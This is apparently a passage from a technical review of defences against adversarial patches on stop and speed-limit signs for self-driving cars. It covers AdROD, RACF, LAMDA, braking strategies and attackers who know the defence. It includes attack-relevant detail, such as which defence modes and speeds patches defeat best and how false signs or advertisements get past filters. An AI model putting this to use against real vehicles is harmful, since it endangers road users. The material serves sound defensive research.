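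### From recovered frames to completed stops

Wu and colleagues first drove towards a printed SysAdv sign on a private road, starting 20 m away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 m, but it worked in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. Averaged over the approach, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the defence's continuous mode and 5.8% against its on-demand mode.

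This is a large improvement in detection, but an undefended car might well have stopped anyway. At 40 km/h, a camera taking 20 frames a second records 14 frames between 20 and 12 m from the sign, enough to confirm it. Hard braking at 6.0 m/s² then stops the car in 10 m, before it reaches the sign.

The defence did less well on recordings from an outside security challenge, in which a car drove at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames against the plain detector. The continuous mode reduced these rates to 31% and 22%, and the on-demand mode reduced both to about 34%. The published rates match whole numbers of frames out of 29 and 32, so the recordings were probably about three seconds long.

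Wu and colleagues tested whether the car would stop, using the driving software OpenCDA in CARLA. The car began to stop after three detections of the sign within a short time, at least two of them in consecutive frames. It slowed to 5 km/h, and a longitudinal controller then brought it to a halt. With an ordinary sign, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without the defence.

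With the patched sign, the undefended car did worse as speed rose. Neither mode of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the continuous mode still missed none, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because the car recorded too few frames for the tracker to establish a track of the sign before losing it.

Which mode left more room before the line also depended on speed. Up to 35 km/h, the on-demand mode left slightly more because it followed the sign steadily once triggered, whereas the continuous mode sometimes had to wait until the detectors disagreed enough. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode left more because it did not wait for the sign to vanish first.

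The highest speed tested was 40 km/h, or 25 mph. In the 2023 tests, several SysAdv signs caused far more violations at 30 and 35 mph than at 25, mostly by preventing the tracker from ever confirming the sign. The on-demand mode can start only after the plain detector has found the sign, so it would be weakest against this kind of patch. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback.

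### How delay turns into distance

Weng and Yun (2026) explain in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* that a delay L between the camera image and the command adds v·L to the stopping distance at speed v, as a driver's reaction time does. At 40 km/h, each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.1 m.

A defence can add delay in two ways: each image takes longer to process, and the confirmation rule takes longer to collect its detections. Suppose a car at 40 km/h needs three detections in a row. In the on-demand mode, suppose also that the tracker has just lost the sign, the extra detectors recover it in the third missed frame, and all three detections have to come after the loss. The car then covers these distances, not counting the processing time of the last image:

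| Perception rate | From first to third detection | From last sighting before the loss to third recovered detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 1.1 m | 2.8 m |
| 10 Hz | 2.2 m | 5.6 m |
| 5 Hz | 4.4 m | 11.1 m |

A car at 40 km/h needs 18 m to stop when braking gently at 3.4 m/s². In the on-demand mode at 5 Hz, it could travel more than half that distance again before it starts braking.

The simulation results fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues ran perception at 5 to 20 Hz. At 20 to 30 km/h, both modes had almost no missed or marginal stops at any rate. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still had no missed stops, but the on-demand mode had more missed and marginal stops at 5 to 10 Hz.

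The low rates are also more realistic for the continuous mode, which cannot reach 20 Hz on the Jetson, so its clean record at 5 Hz is more relevant than its record at 20 Hz. However, Wu and colleagues describe only a lower update rate. On the real computer, each result would also arrive almost 0.2 seconds after its image, and a car at 40 km/h would travel another 2 m in that time.

Delays of this size can greatly affect driving. Weng and Yun had a single neural network steer, accelerate and brake in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most one. They also lengthened the interval between commands, so the delay may not be the only cause of the failures. A car that uses AdROD only to find stop signs would not necessarily fail at the same delay.

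They had the network use smaller images most of the time and switch to full resolution near traffic lights, where the extra computing helped most. This cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 in one setting. A car with a map could similarly switch on AdROD's continuous mode near known stop signs, before any patch has had an effect.

### Bridging a gap in detection

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, corrected the distance used for braking and left the detector unchanged. Their small research car measured the distance to a stop sign with a depth camera and compared it with a lidar reading. When the two differed enough, the software shifted towards a corrected distance, based partly on a forecast from earlier measurements. It used the lidar only to detect the difference, because the lidar distances were too noisy to use directly.

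The researchers placed a patch over the sign once the car had detected it steadily. Patches covering 30% or 60% of the sign lowered the detector's confidence but never prevented braking, because the controller could still brake on the occasional detections that remained. Patches covering at least 90% stopped detection throughout the braking phase.

The main trials used these large patches for between half a second and three seconds. A stop counted only if the car braked in time:

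| Setting | Successful stops | Average braking delay when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Patch | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Patch, with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The correction brought the average braking delay almost back to normal, but that average leaves out the six failures. If the stops were independent, six failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate from 8% to 39%. The number of stops is also uncertain, because Tsai and colleagues describe ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20.

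Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch stayed in place for three seconds. The correction in effect keeps a detected sign in the car's memory for a short time. Most of the production cars tested in 2024 kept a sign in memory for at least a minute, so the same interruption might not have affected them. It is also unclear how much the printed pattern contributed, because plain card covering 90% of a stop sign would probably hide it too.

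### Braking harder after a late detection

A car can sometimes compensate for a late detection without a better detector. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in CARLA at 85 km/h. Their car originally braked with constant force once it detected a stop sign. It stopped about 4 m before an ordinary sign but about 10 m past an altered one. If it braked equally hard in both cases, the alteration delayed detection by about 15 m, or 0.6 seconds.

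The first defence estimated the distance d to the sign from the sign's height in the image, then calculated v²/(2d), the deceleration needed to stop from speed v. The car braked harder the closer it was to the sign, and it now stopped 7 m before the altered sign. The second defence applied full braking when a side camera detected the sign, and the car stopped 3 m before it.

Adjusted braking worked because the original car could brake harder than it did, so it would not help a car that already brakes as hard as it can. The side camera may add little independent information, because it sees the same altered sign from a slightly different angle. It is also unclear how much of the side-camera setup's benefit came from the camera and how much from the full braking.

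Romano Martinez and colleagues report that the car stopped completely on three maps with both defences active, but it may not always have stopped before the sign. In one case, it began braking 26 m from an altered sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. If it was again travelling at 85 km/h and slowed evenly, it needed 30 m and stopped about 4 m past the sign.

The report gives only one stopping position for each condition, so it does not show how much the result varies. Stopping from 85 km/h in about 2.7 seconds requires a deceleration of nearly 9 m/s², well above the 6.0 m/s² used for hard braking in the 2023 stop-sign tests. Braking this hard also increases the risk to following traffic.

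### Speed limits: better labels, no driving tests

Papers on defences for speed-limit signs mostly report how well the defences classify pictures. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) introduced LAMDA, a training method that teaches a classifier to relate each sign to a written description, such as "white sign, red border, number 50". The text part is needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower than before.

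In a physical test of LAMDA, researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m. Four networks classified each picture, which gave 16 cases. The networks got six right with ordinary training and 12 with LAMDA. Even if the cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. All the pictures were also taken very close to the sign. At 35 mph, a car covers 4.58 m in 0.3 seconds, or about six frames.

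The gains were smaller on a large collection of German signs with the same type of patch. One network's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 54.8%. If these were the shares of frames read correctly on an approach, and frames were independent, the average wait for four correct readings in a row would fall from 29 frames to 22. That would help a slow car more than a fast one. LAMDA still improved results for every network under every attack tested, while each of the nine other defences worsened them for at least one combination of network and attack.

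*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) points out that image cleaning can make a speed limit ambiguous by covering a suspicious part of the sign. An 80 with its left side covered could be read as a 30.

Another defence, in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024), takes a majority vote between the current image and older street-level photographs of the same sign. This could expose a new sticker, but it could also reject a speed limit that the authorities have just changed, because the older photographs show the previous limit.

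### A 65 mph sign read as 55

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) describes an older defence whose results are detailed enough to estimate how a car might act on them. The defence combined a classifier with software that reads text. If the text matched a known sign, the system used the text. Otherwise, two classifiers voted on 18 randomly cropped versions of the picture. Under a strong digital attack, this raised accuracy from 8% to 87%.

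The system recognised only 73% of the 65 mph signs, or about 98 of 134 pictures, and sometimes read them as 55. Based on the published precision figures, it wrongly reported 55 about 13 times across all the other signs, so at most about 13 of the 36 misread 65 mph signs were read as 55. It wrongly reported 65 only about once.

Suppose a car takes five readings and accepts a value if at least three agree. If each reading is correct with probability 0.73 and the readings are independent, the car accepts 65 with probability

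10·0.73³·0.27² + 5·0.73⁴·0.27 + 0.73⁵ = 0.87

The value 55 would win the vote on less than 1% of approaches, because at most 10% of readings contain that error. On most other approaches, no value would win and the car would keep its old limit.

But successive frames show the same sign under nearly the same conditions. If the five readings are always identical, voting changes nothing, and the car is still right on 73% of approaches and accepts a reading of 55 on up to 10%. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If 55% of approaches give five correct readings and the rest give two, 73% of readings are still correct, but the vote is right on only 55% of approaches.

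The attack also altered the whole picture digitally and targeted only the first classifier. Tape on the digits would affect the text reader directly, so the 73% and 87% figures cannot be used to predict how the system would perform on a tampered road sign.

### Reading too low or too high

If the car reads a 65 mph limit as 55 mph and brakes at 3.5 m/s², a driver behind who reacts after 2.5 seconds and then brakes at 6.0 m/s² gets 10 m closer. That is dangerous only if the gap started under 0.35 seconds. If the car slows at 1 m/s² instead, the following driver gets less than 4 m closer, and the main effect of the error is a delay of about half a minute over 5 km.

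If a car reads 55 mph as 65 mph and drives at that speed, its braking distance grows from 50 to 70 m at a deceleration of 6.0 m/s². It would still be travelling at 35 mph at the point where a car braking from 55 mph would have stopped. A 10 mph error is therefore usually worse when the reading is too high than when it is too low.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* warns that a large error, such as reading a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road, could cause a rear-end collision. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements that a Mobileye camera read as limits of 30 and 50 km/h, and suggests that one on a bus could slow a group of cars. A defence that always chose the lower of two readings would make such an attack easier. Slowing gently for a new limit reduces the danger from both small and large errors, but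 the car then spends longer above a genuine lower limit.

### Attackers who know the defence

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested attacks made for other networks and left attacks by someone with access to the defended network to future work. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who know how AdROD works and can generate sample detectors, but do not know the random numbers used on the road. The best patch designed with this knowledge succeeded in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed without it. Patches also designed to make the detectors agree with each other did worse, because the two aims conflict.

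These results are encouraging, but they concern the continuous mode on single images. In the on-demand mode, an attacker can instead target the tracker that triggers it. *FlyTrap* describes how an attack can also target checks over time by keeping the cues they rely on consistent. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* notes that a pattern with the same effect in most frames leaves little inconsistency to find.

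### False detections and invented signs

Wu and colleagues designed AdROD against attacks on real objects, and state that it does not address attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. If the plain detector reports a false stop sign and the other detectors find nothing, AdROD's method of combining results keeps the report, since the others might have missed a real sign. The three-detection rule filters out brief errors, but a printed false sign stays in view and can pass it. The driving tests always included a real stop sign, so they also do not show how often the defended car would stop without one.

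The same trade-off appears in defences that try to remove false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested three patch removers against DiffSign, its generated pictures that detectors mistake for signs:

| Patch remover | False signs still detected | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
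| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

The third, SAC, let 58% of the false signs through. A car using NutNet would miss nearly every real sign, although NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks. ContraNet, which compares the meaning of a picture with the features the detector responds to, caught the false signs that had no text but missed some that did.

Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether a detected object exists or makes sense in its surroundings. A map could help check a permanent stop sign, but it may not show a temporary speed limit at road works.
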